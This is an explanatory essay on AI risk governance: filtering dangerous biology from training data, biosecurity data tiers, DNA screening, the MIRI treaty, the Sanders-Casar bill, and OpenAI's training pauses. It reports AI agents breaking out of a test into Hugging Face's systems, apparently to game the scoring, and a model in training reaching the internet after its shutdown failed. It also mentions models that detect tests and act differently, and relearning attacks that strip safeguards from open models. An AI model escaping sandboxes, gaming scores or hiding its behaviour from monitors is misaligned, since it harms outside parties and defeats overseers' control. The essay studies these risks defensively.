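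The severity of the danger is harder to judge. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past weapons programmes, theoretical possibilities had repeatedly proved unworkable in practice. She thought regulation could be premature until someone showed that the software would make a weapon easier to develop. That history is a good reason to doubt the list of 40,000 molecules, since nobody knows which of them would work. But the team also showed how easily it could redirect medical software, and that finding does not depend on how toxic the molecules are.

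Urbina and his colleagues suggested checking people's credentials before giving them models, data or code that they could readily misuse. They also wanted developers to offer models through an online interface, which could limit what each user generates. These procedural rules about access would do little about software and data that people can already download, such as those the team had used.

### Leaving hazardous data out of training

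Developers can also limit a model's capabilities by choosing its training data. A requirement to leave out hazardous data is a content rule that applies to the model but not to researchers.

For toxic chemicals, such a rule would seriously hinder drug safety work. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals needed toxicity data to keep its medicines safe, and chemists cannot use a model to identify poisonous molecules if it was never trained on such data. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (2023) proposed restrictions but acknowledged that open toxicity data helps researchers assess new molecules. It also predicted that a government could rebuild the missing data, so its restrictions were meant to stop only people with low or moderate resources.

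General language models need specialised text on dangerous pathogens much less than biological models do. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when developers remove such text from the training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from unfiltered text. The strictest filter removed every document that contained two or more terms from a list drawn from papers on hazardous biology. It removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final phase.

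Most of those documents were probably harmless, since a news story about an outbreak could use the same terms. For a weaker filter, the team therefore used a second program to check the flagged documents in the final phase and restore those it classified as safe. This reduced the share removed in that phase to 4.96 per cent. The second program used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train the model.

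The researchers then tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The test had a flaw: always choosing the longest answer would score 46 per cent, when guessing among the four options should score 25. The team discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. It also prepared a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the model never saw the options side by side. For this version, the team measured the model's perplexity on each answer, which is lower when the model predicts the text better.

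On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

The team also tested whether someone who downloaded a model could put the knowledge back. Most safeguards for open models are added after the main training, and an attacker can usually undo them with a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning the knowledge after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the other safeguards could withstand. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of those safeguards, but it taught the filtered models nothing about the hazardous subjects.

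### What the filter did not prevent

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many. Each attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and an attacker with those resources could probably keep going. They think good training material would be harder to get, because the papers and questions used in their tests cost more than $200,000 to assemble. They do not know how much material an attacker would need.

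A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. The team wrote 1,000 new questions, and the filtered models answered them well when each came with a scientific abstract containing the answer. A model connected to a search engine might therefore find much of what its developer had removed. Another safeguard made models worse at using the supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood both the abstracts and further training. This weakness matters less when the information is easy to find, because an attacker with a search engine could read the papers without the model's help.

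The evidence is also limited to small, text-only models that were weaker than others of their size. The questions tested factual knowledge, which is very different from the ability to help make a weapon. The list of blocked terms came from papers collected by the people who wrote the test, so the filter suited the test unusually well. A developer trying to remove other kinds of dangerous knowledge might have less success.

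Filtering may work only for precise technical knowledge. Other researchers removed abusive and otherwise harmful text from training data, and some of their models became easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the results differ because a model can learn a precise technical fact only from the few documents that contain it, but can pick up tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes almost anywhere.

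Filtering out the most hazardous documents also gathers them into one convenient collection. The team published its models and code but not that collection.

Some companies already filter their data. OpenAI said it removed hazardous biosecurity knowledge from an open model's training data, using filters it had built for GPT-4o, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025). But O'Brien and colleagues found that no frontier developer had explained precisely what it removed or how it checked the result, so outsiders cannot verify the filtering.

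### The viruses missing from Evo 2

Some biological models learn from DNA sequences instead of text. The Arc Institute in California released one such model, Evo 2, in February 2025. Evo 2 learned from more than 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA and RNA. The nucleotides came from over 128,000 genomes, according to the institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains*. Researchers can use the model to predict the effects of genetic changes and to design new sequences. The institute also released the model's weights, code and training data.

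Before training, the developers removed the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and people. The exclusion had the intended effect at first. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model did poorly at predicting how changes would affect viruses that infect humans. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, saw a similar drop in performance when they left out viral proteins.

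Some of the same researchers then trained Evo 2 further on the kind of data its developers had excluded. Its perplexity fell on viral sequences it had not seen before, and it improved on a related prediction task. A model that guessed evenly among the four letters of DNA would have a perplexity of 4, so a fall means that the model has found some pattern in the sequences, but not that it can design a working virus. The researchers compared the retrained model with the original Evo 2, which shows that some ability returned but not how much was still missing.

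This result is less encouraging than the one for text. The two studies used different kinds of model, data and test, so neither shows how well filtering works in general. But reversing an exclusion requires the missing data, and Evo 2's developers had no control over that data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out that other people can train a filtered model on whatever is still on the web.

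### Grading data by hazard

Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore restrict access to the data itself. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), based on what an AI model could learn from each kind of data. The levels are named after laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond.

| Level | What a model could learn | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of particular concern; this covers the vast majority of biological data | None |
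| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with a record of use |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Proof of identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in viruses likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening in advance |

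The scheme combines the two kinds of rule. The content of a dataset determines its level, but a researcher who meets the conditions can use even the most hazardous data. At the top two levels, the work would take place in a trusted research environment, where researchers send their program to a secure computer that holds the data and take away only results that someone has checked. Health researchers already study patient records this way, for example through OpenSAFELY in England, though not to train large AI models. The operators could also refuse to let researchers take away the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data.

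Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to set up an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the detailed rules. The rules would bind private companies as well as government-funded scientists. They would apply only to new data, so they would not remove viral sequences already public.

That limit may not matter much if the most dangerous abilities depend on measurements of what particular mutations do, which laboratories are still producing. Bloomfield and colleagues assume they do. But some models already predict from a virus's sequence alone how well it will spread or survive, and the researchers accept that the levels would need revision if sequences turned out to be enough.

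The definitions also need work. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier policies on dual-use research as too vague because they relied on what scientists "reasonably anticipated", but their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 all begin with that phrase. They expect the board to replace it with lists of virus families, types of data and quantities, which researchers could apply without guessing. Like lists of pathogens, though, these could miss unforeseen hazards.

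The idea gained support in 2026 but remained a proposal. More than 100 researchers had endorsed the appeal for data controls that followed the 2025 Asilomar meeting, and in February *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black et al., 2026) made the case for them in *Science*. Jaspreet Pannu, a co-author, told Axios that there was still no expert-backed guidance on which data was risky, so some developers were making their best guess. In May, Jon Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, proposed managed access partly to make data more useful to scientists. He argued that American biological data was scattered among incompatible systems and that a common framework would help.

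Similar controls could apply to finished models. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington, suggests sorting tools by risk and checking that users are who they claim to be and have a legitimate purpose. This would suit models hosted by their developers, but it would come too late for Evo 2, whose weights anyone can already download.

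### Screening DNA orders

Someone still has to make whatever a model designs. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that produce it to order, and these companies use software to compare each requested sequence with the sequences of known toxins and pathogens. A person reviews any order that looks suspicious. Although the software checks content, screening mainly restricts how research is carried out, because scientists can study and design what they like and face a check only when they order the physical material.

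AI can make that check less reliable. A protein design program can change much of a protein's sequence while trying to preserve its function. Software that looks for familiar sequences may then fail to recognise the protein. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *The Paraphrase Project*, used open-source tools to test how often this would happen. They generated more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to heise online, a German technology news site.

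The systems could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences. The team worked with DNA companies on software patches that greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to function like the originals. The software does not need to detect redesigned toxins that no longer work, because they pose no threat.

Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft had written a first technical report in October 2023, and the full paper appeared in *Science* two years later, when the patches were already in use. This process resembled coordinated disclosure in computer security. It also shows an advantage of screening over filtering training data, since a company can update its screening software whenever someone finds a gap, but a developer cannot patch model weights it has already released.

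The team still had to decide what to do with data and methods that could help someone evade screening. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team arranged for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, to control access to them in tiers. American officials had failed to build a similar system for the bird flu papers, so the IBBIS arrangement is a useful precedent. In this case, though, the authors wanted the restriction. Such a system would be harder to run if the authors objected, or if governments disagreed about who should qualify for access.

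Screening has gaps that no patch will close. One expert told the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, that the software would eventually have to recognise dangerous proteins unlike any known today. A laboratory with its own equipment can also make what it wants without placing an order. James Diggans, one of Wittmann's co-authors, pointed to a 2023 US executive order that encouraged equipment makers to screen their customers, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). Screening also does not cover toxic chemicals like those Urbina's program generated, and the team behind that experiment found few checks, if any, on companies that make new chemicals to order.

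The difficulty of laboratory work also provides some protection. Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* reports that Evo 2's developers say testing designs remains a major challenge, because making long pieces of DNA and putting them into living cells is slow and expensive. That protection will weaken as the work gets cheaper, and researchers working on defenses have strong reasons to make it cheaper.

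### The burden on defensive research

Scientists need data on dangerous viruses to develop vaccines, tests and treatments. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher asks how the grading scheme would have worked early in the pandemic. Laboratories around the world were then racing to understand a new virus, and even a few weeks spent applying for data access could have delayed tests and vaccines.

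Bloomfield and colleagues reply that the government should lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. At other times, researchers would have a guaranteed deadline for each decision and a right to appeal to an independent body. The team has good reason to insist on deadlines, because NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to answer. Scientists have also complained that some of these committees' decisions seem arbitrary.

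The exemption would help once officials recognised an outbreak, but not with research done beforehand. COVID-19 vaccine developers relied on years of earlier work on related coronaviruses. Scientists doing such work would have to use the ordinary system, so its speed matters more than the exemption. They would also need secure computers powerful enough to train AI models, which small laboratories could not afford. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform, with fees covering its running costs. If Congress passed the rules without funding the platform, much of this research would probably move to the richest laboratories.

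Restricting data could also make other restrictions unnecessary. If attackers could not get the data needed to retrain a model, developers would have less reason to keep its weights private, and defensive researchers could use it freely. For models that stay on a company's own servers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could also help these researchers by connecting a filtered model to a database of hazardous biology that only vetted scientists can use. This would work because a filtered model can still use information that someone supplies.

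## Proposals to prohibit AI research

Controls on biological data would keep one kind of dangerous knowledge out of AI models, but some people want to stop research that makes models more capable in general. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four MIRI researchers published in November 2025. They think nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe and that building one could kill everyone. They would halt progress towards it, perhaps for decades, until the field had a long record of solving safety problems. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will to sign the agreement.

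### Limits on training and chips

The MIRI researchers would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose to limit the amount of computation instead.

| Operations used in training | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No report or approval | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | 7.3 days to 2 years |
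| Over 10²³, for further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned | Over 73 days |
| Over 10²⁴ | Banned | Over 2 years |

The times assume that the chips use fast 8-bit arithmetic and run at half their maximum speed, or 50 per cent utilisation.

A developer who wanted to train a model in the monitored range would have to submit the code and give the treaty body supervised access to the data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. The treaty body could later pause the training if the model showed worrying abilities.

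The ban begins at a low level of computation. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. People could keep using those models, since many of the weights are already public, but the 10²³ limit on further training would stop anyone from improving them much that way.

The treaty would also require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. A lower limit would be harder to enforce. The MIRI researchers think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, but might have great difficulty finding one with fewer than 100.

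Finally, anyone training a model in the monitored range could use only techniques on an approved list. The list would cover model design, training algorithms and methods for selecting or generating data, but not methods for prompting a finished model.

### Who decides what research is banned

These limits would become less effective if researchers kept finding more efficient methods. The MIRI researchers cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Someone with 16 H100s could then train it in about a week without telling anyone. Governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. The MIRI researchers call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but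 think the limits on chips cannot last without it.

Article VIII of the draft restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose models, if they would significantly advance the models towards superintelligence or greatly reduce the computation required;
- ways to train models outside monitored facilities or to evade the limits on computation;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
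- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities towards superintelligence.

The treaty body's Research Controls division would decide which of this research to ban and which only to monitor, and could also change the definition of restricted research. Every member state would have a representative in the division, but the United States and China would initially be the only members of the treaty's Executive Council, and either could veto a decision. In an emergency, the head of the treaty body could change the definition alone, which could immediately make a researcher's project illegal. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it, so either could end an emergency ban on a method it wanted to use.

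Article VIII is broad partly on purpose, because somebody might invent an approach to AI that needs few chips. Its breadth also makes it vague. Researchers who find a way to train an X-ray model on less data may have found a better way to train every model, and they would have to guess whether the division would consider the improvement significant. The draft lets them ask the division for a ruling, and each country would provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. These provisions would help a cautious researcher who recognised the problem early, but would be less useful to one who understood what the method could do only after it worked. Virologists face the same difficulty under the American rules on gain-of-function research.

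### An experiment below every limit

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much computing power researchers need to find better training methods. He listed 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and used the paper that introduced each one to estimate the hardware and number of operations behind its experiments. Researchers could have developed about half of the innovations with no more than eight H100s. They could also have developed about half with no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, which Aaron Scher of MIRI, in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, puts at around 10²¹.

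Suppose the team looking for a cheaper way to train frontier models tests its idea on a small model, using eight H100s and 10²¹ operations. Each chip can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 50 per cent utilisation, the experiment takes about three days:

8 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second

10²¹ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 250,000 seconds ≈ 2.9 days

The experiment would take less than five days even at 30 per cent utilisation. The team has only half as many chips as the treaty allows outside monitored facilities, and the experiment uses a tenth of the computation allowed without reporting. The team could run ten such experiments in a month on chips that cost about $250,000 in 2025. Some important discoveries needed far less computation. The experiments behind the transformer, the design used in nearly all large language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations,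 which the team's eight chips could perform in under three hours.

If the new method cut the necessary computation to a tenth, an unmonitored run of 10²² operations could produce a model that previously required 10²³. The MIRI researchers would therefore restrict research as well as chips. If the team later tried to use its method in a monitored run, inspectors would find a technique in the code that was not on the approved list, which would be evidence of banned research.

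Barnett's figures probably understate how much computing power researchers used, because he counted only published experiments and left out failed attempts and most later tests on larger models. Scher notes that many ideas work in small experiments but fail at scale, so a hidden team might find several promising methods without knowing which would improve a frontier model. However, researchers with little computing power would probably learn to use it more efficiently.

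Limits on chips may also block more research in future. Barnett found that the median computation used to develop an innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If this continued, the median would reach 10²⁴ operations by 2028. Some methods need many chips at once, even if only briefly. Researchers developed ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's memory among chips, on hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s, more than the treaty would allow.

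Barnett works at MIRI and later helped to write the draft treaty, so he is not a neutral judge of whether it is needed. But others can check his list of innovations and his estimates. The data support his modest conclusion that limits on computing power alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically, but they do not show that a ban on ideas would work better.

### How inspectors could detect banned research

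Scher lists 28 measures that could help governments check whether others obey a research ban. They include ways to find secret projects, monitor known AI companies, check how declared chips are used and keep dangerous tools from spreading. Several would only discourage violations, and others need years of development.

He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways to find secret projects. A treaty could copy the reward scheme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. It could also offer asylum to informants and their families. These measures would be a much greater threat to a government project with hundreds of employees than to three friends with eight chips.

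Known AI companies would be easier to monitor. Inspectors could require these companies to let an AI program read all their code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. The inspectors would still have to make sure that the program received all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

Inspectors could check each training run on large declared clusters for new methods. A secret team could still make a discovery, but it could not use it on these clusters, which hold most of the world's computing power. Inspectors could also test new models for unexplained abilities. If both computing power and research had stopped advancing, a sudden improvement would suggest that someone had broken the rules. But some models can recognise a test and behave differently, so Scher would treat an unexpected result only as a reason to investigate.

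None of these measures reliably detects small experiments. Scher knows of no method that could locate every cluster of eight H100s in the world, so a ban would depend heavily on people's willingness to obey it. He guesses that criminal penalties and social disapproval would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls this speculative.

If he is right, even an imperfect ban could delay progress for a long time. If work fell to 10 per cent of its previous level and progress slowed in proportion, a hundredfold gain in efficiency would take about 42 years instead of a little over four. The assumption of proportional slowing is crude, because a single lucky discovery could produce a large part of that gain. The MIRI researchers cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the necessary computation by a factor of about seven.

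### AI systems as researchers

The calculation also assumes that people do the research. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any treaty takes effect. A secret project now needs both experts and chips, but once AI systems can replace the experts, it would need only chips and a copy of a capable model. It would have no scientists to interview, no employees who might inform on it, and no researchers who would risk their careers by breaking a criminal law.

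Scher suggests using software to check what people ask AI models and what the models produce, so that inspectors can detect banned research. Many companies already use similar software to detect other misuse. But users could disguise their requests. Running a model also takes relatively few chips, so nearly all suitable chips would need monitoring, including many in clusters too small for inspectors to find.

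Governments could instead try to prevent anyone from building models that can do AI research. Scher gives the example of a rule that would limit computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and cap the model's score on tests of AI research. This resembles removing dangerous biology from training data, but code is far more useful to ordinary customers. Proving that a model lacks an ability is also hard, since someone may later find a better way to bring it out.

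One advantage of monitoring AI systems is that searching a model's output raises fewer legal and moral objections than questioning a scientist. But the user's privacy still matters, because the inspectors' software would also see the user's requests.

The MIRI researchers wrote that the AI models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance research very much, so the draft focuses on stopping new training. A government that waited until models could do the research themselves would also have to control how people use existing models.

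### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The main American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September. They were responding partly to recent cases in which AI models had broken into other companies' systems, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office.

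Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. It would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The department would monitor frontier models for dangerous abilities and supervise the removal of those abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

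An individual who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action that forces the company to dissolve.

The permanent ban is a content rule, because no precautions would make superintelligence legal. The pause is temporary, and whether the approval system that followed it restricted content or procedure would depend on the department's grounds for refusal. The sponsors' summaries do not mention a separate ban on small experiments with algorithms. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* does report Casar saying that the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human help. The team with eight chips consists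 of people, so its work does not fit that description. Unless the law counted this work as advanced AI development, the team could keep looking for a cheaper training method during the pause, although the MIRI treaty might ban the same work.

When the sponsors introduced the bill, the Los Angeles Times reported that it was unlikely to pass, because Republicans controlled Congress and had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. President Trump had told the United Nations the day before, "We will only encourage superintelligence." Sanders and Casar hoped that Democrats would make the bill a priority if they won both houses in November. Employees of several leading AI companies supported it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, who said he was speaking for himself.

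### Whether the bill could ban existing models

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence in the three weeks between announcing and introducing the bill. The original definition, in Sanders and Casar's summary *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so.

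That definition could easily have applied to models already on sale. A chatbot that translates dozens of languages, writes software and answers difficult exam questions matches most people at a broad range of tasks. The clause about modification could have extended the ban to published weights that needed only a little further training to meet the definition. If a court had read the law this way, companies would have been selling banned products, and the new agency would have had to supervise their destruction.

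The definition in the later announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, is narrower. It omits the clause about modification and requires a system to exceed human performance "across most domains", which excludes a model that only equals people or surpasses them in a few subjects. But the definition does not specify which people. A leading chatbot may already be better than an average adult at most written tasks, but it would probably not outperform the best expert in each field. Whether a system qualifies also depends on what counts as a domain, since a model may write an excellent business plan but be unable to run the business for a year.

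A court would probably not apply the narrower definition to current chatbots. The bill treats advanced AI separately and only pauses it, which would make little sense if most advanced models were already illegal. Still, developers could face up to 20 years in prison if a court interpreted the definition differently. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that does not make clear what it forbids.

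The definition also covers any system able to destroy or disempower humanity, whatever its performance in other fields. This criterion is closer to what the sponsors fear, but nobody can safely test for it, and experts disagree about which abilities would be sufficient. The MIRI treaty defines superintelligence almost identically, as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors need not prove that a system could do this, however, because the treaty body assumes that any developer who exceeds the limits on computation without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Developers can count operations before they begin, so they would know when they were breaking the law. But the treaty would also ban many large models that could not threaten anyone.

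The bill could use the same solution by setting a limit on computation or listing particular tests, and letting the new department update them. A fixed limit would become outdated as methods improved, but letting officials change it would give them much of the discretion that makes Article VIII uncertain.

### Surveillance and free speech

To enforce a research ban, governments would have to monitor scientists. Under the MIRI treaty, American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted subjects, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations. The MIRI researchers estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and Scher thinks that tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research. A hostile government could use these powers against its critics, and Scher accepts that some of his measures could help governments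 suppress legitimate research or political opposition.

The MIRI researchers reply that the alternative is a greater threat to freedom. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. This will persuade only readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Another of their arguments depends less on such predictions. If research continued to make training cheaper, any limit on what people could build would require inspectors to monitor more and more ordinary computers. Watching a few thousand specialists would then be less intrusive than watching everyone. But this supports the research ban only if governments should limit training in the first place.

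Free speech is a harder problem in the United States. Article VIII would forbid states to fund, publish or teach prohibited research. Its drafters cite the "born secret" law as a precedent, but whether that law is constitutional is unsettled, and a treaty cannot override the First Amendment. The government would have a stronger legal case if it only refused to fund the research or restricted the use of chips. But a treaty limited to those measures would protect less, since anyone with eight chips could test a method they had read about in a paper.

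### Lost benefits

A long halt would also delay medicines, scientific discoveries and other benefits that better AI might bring. The MIRI researchers accept these delays but try to reduce them. Under their proposal, people could keep running existing models, and the treaty body could allow larger training runs for uses it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

These exceptions depend on separating specialised research from general research, which is often impossible at the start. The researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 were mainly trying to improve machine translation. Their project might have qualified under Article VIII as work on a particular application, and the exception would then have allowed one of the most important advances in general AI. If the Research Controls division had foreseen this and stopped the project, it would also have prevented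 the improvement in translation. The division could reduce such mistakes by allowing applied projects to begin and reviewing their methods before publication, but it would then be reviewing discoveries that had already been made.

How much loss is acceptable depends mainly on how large the danger is. The MIRI researchers argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction justifies the halt. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller, or that AI will soon save many lives, could reasonably reject the treaty without disputing its technical details. Even people who share the researchers' fear may think a short pause would be enough, because AI systems could then help solve the safety problem. The researchers reply that an AI system good enough to do this might itself be dangerous, and that nobody could be confident its solution was right.

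### Rivals abroad

A ban in one country would achieve little if other countries continued. In 2025 the MIRI researchers estimated that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, another developer might catch up in a couple of years. This is a serious objection to the Sanders-Casar bill considered alone. The bill instructs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but can't make other countries agree.

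The treaty addresses the objection more directly by requiring members to deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed outside, and by allowing sanctions on them. Countries that joined would keep their access to chips. If these measures failed, the draft would let members take stronger action to stop a project, and it argues that self-defence might justify attacking first. Such an attack could start a war, especially if it were based on uncertain evidence about a small laboratory.

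Another weakness of the treaty is that the United States and China could each block short-notice inspections of their own laboratories. Both would be first members of the Executive Council, which must agree unanimously before inspectors can visit a suspected site at short notice. Both would keep their own intelligence services, and a refusal would look suspicious, but suspicion is poor evidence for accusing a nuclear power of cheating. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, countries have no right to refuse a challenge inspection, though no member has ever requested one. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. This would remove the veto over individual inspections, if both governments were willing to give it up.

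## Rules for how frontier models are trained and tested

The MIRI treaty and the Sanders-Casar bill would forbid developers from building certain models. AI companies responded to the accidents of 2026 mainly with rules that changed how they trained and tested models but let them keep making the models more capable.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. An agent is a model that carries out a series of actions on a computer with little supervision. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated, but they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

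The attack was a laboratory accident that did harm outside the laboratory. Rules about release could not have prevented it, because it happened during research and involved unreleased models.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had included a rule for this stage since April 2025, but only for the most dangerous models. If a model reached "High" capability, OpenAI had to reduce the risks before deploying it. If it reached "Critical", OpenAI also needed safeguards during development, whether or not it planned a release. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that Astra, then still in development, might be Critical for cybersecurity, which gave it a reason besides Hugging Face to tighten its research rules.

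### The training pauses

Most of the pauses that followed affected reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for succeeding. This training can give a powerful model tools and network access, so a mistake can have effects outside the experiment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's first three pauses, and the fourth came in September.

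| What OpenAI stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|
| Frontier models running in research clusters with the ability to execute code or reach the internet | Gradually, after a check of each project |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | After two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 1 October |

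The September pause followed a second escape, on 20 September, when a research model in training gained limited access to the internet and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the problem within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). A month earlier, OpenAI had said it expected its staff to pause the work if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

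OpenAI restarted the training after 11 days but did not announce this until 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had barred its models from the internet during training and set teams of AI agents to look for ways out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed. The company also made such tests part of the evidence for deciding whether future training was safe to continue.

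Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a very large body of text. The company said the decision was not a response to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. A spokesperson also said that delaying one recent model had allowed more work on security.

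A pause's usefulness depends on the work done during it. OpenAI used the September pause to find and repair weaknesses, which is better evidence of progress than the length of the pause. But the company itself decided when to stop and when to restart, and the public learned of the restart three weeks after it happened.

### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, while that pause was in force, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe.

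Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as an argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to development, including designing, training and fine-tuning a model. Under that approach, a developer would have to justify its research before it had anything to release.

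Suppose the team with the cheaper training method worked at OpenAI and wanted to try it in a frontier reinforcement learning run. Under the guidelines, the team would first check the training tasks, using both AI tools and human reviewers, because a badly designed task can reward a model for cheating. It would measure how often the model recognised that it was being tested, and decide in advance what rate would block the run. The programs that grade the model's answers should not have access to its written reasoning, because the model might otherwise learn to write reasoning that earned high scores but hid what it was doing.

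The team would then use partly trained versions of the model to attack its own sandbox, the closed environment the model runs in, and fix any gaps. It would store records of the agents' actions where nobody could alter them. During the run, a monitoring system would alert someone on call to any serious problem, and the run would pause automatically if nobody responded in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes most of these measures.

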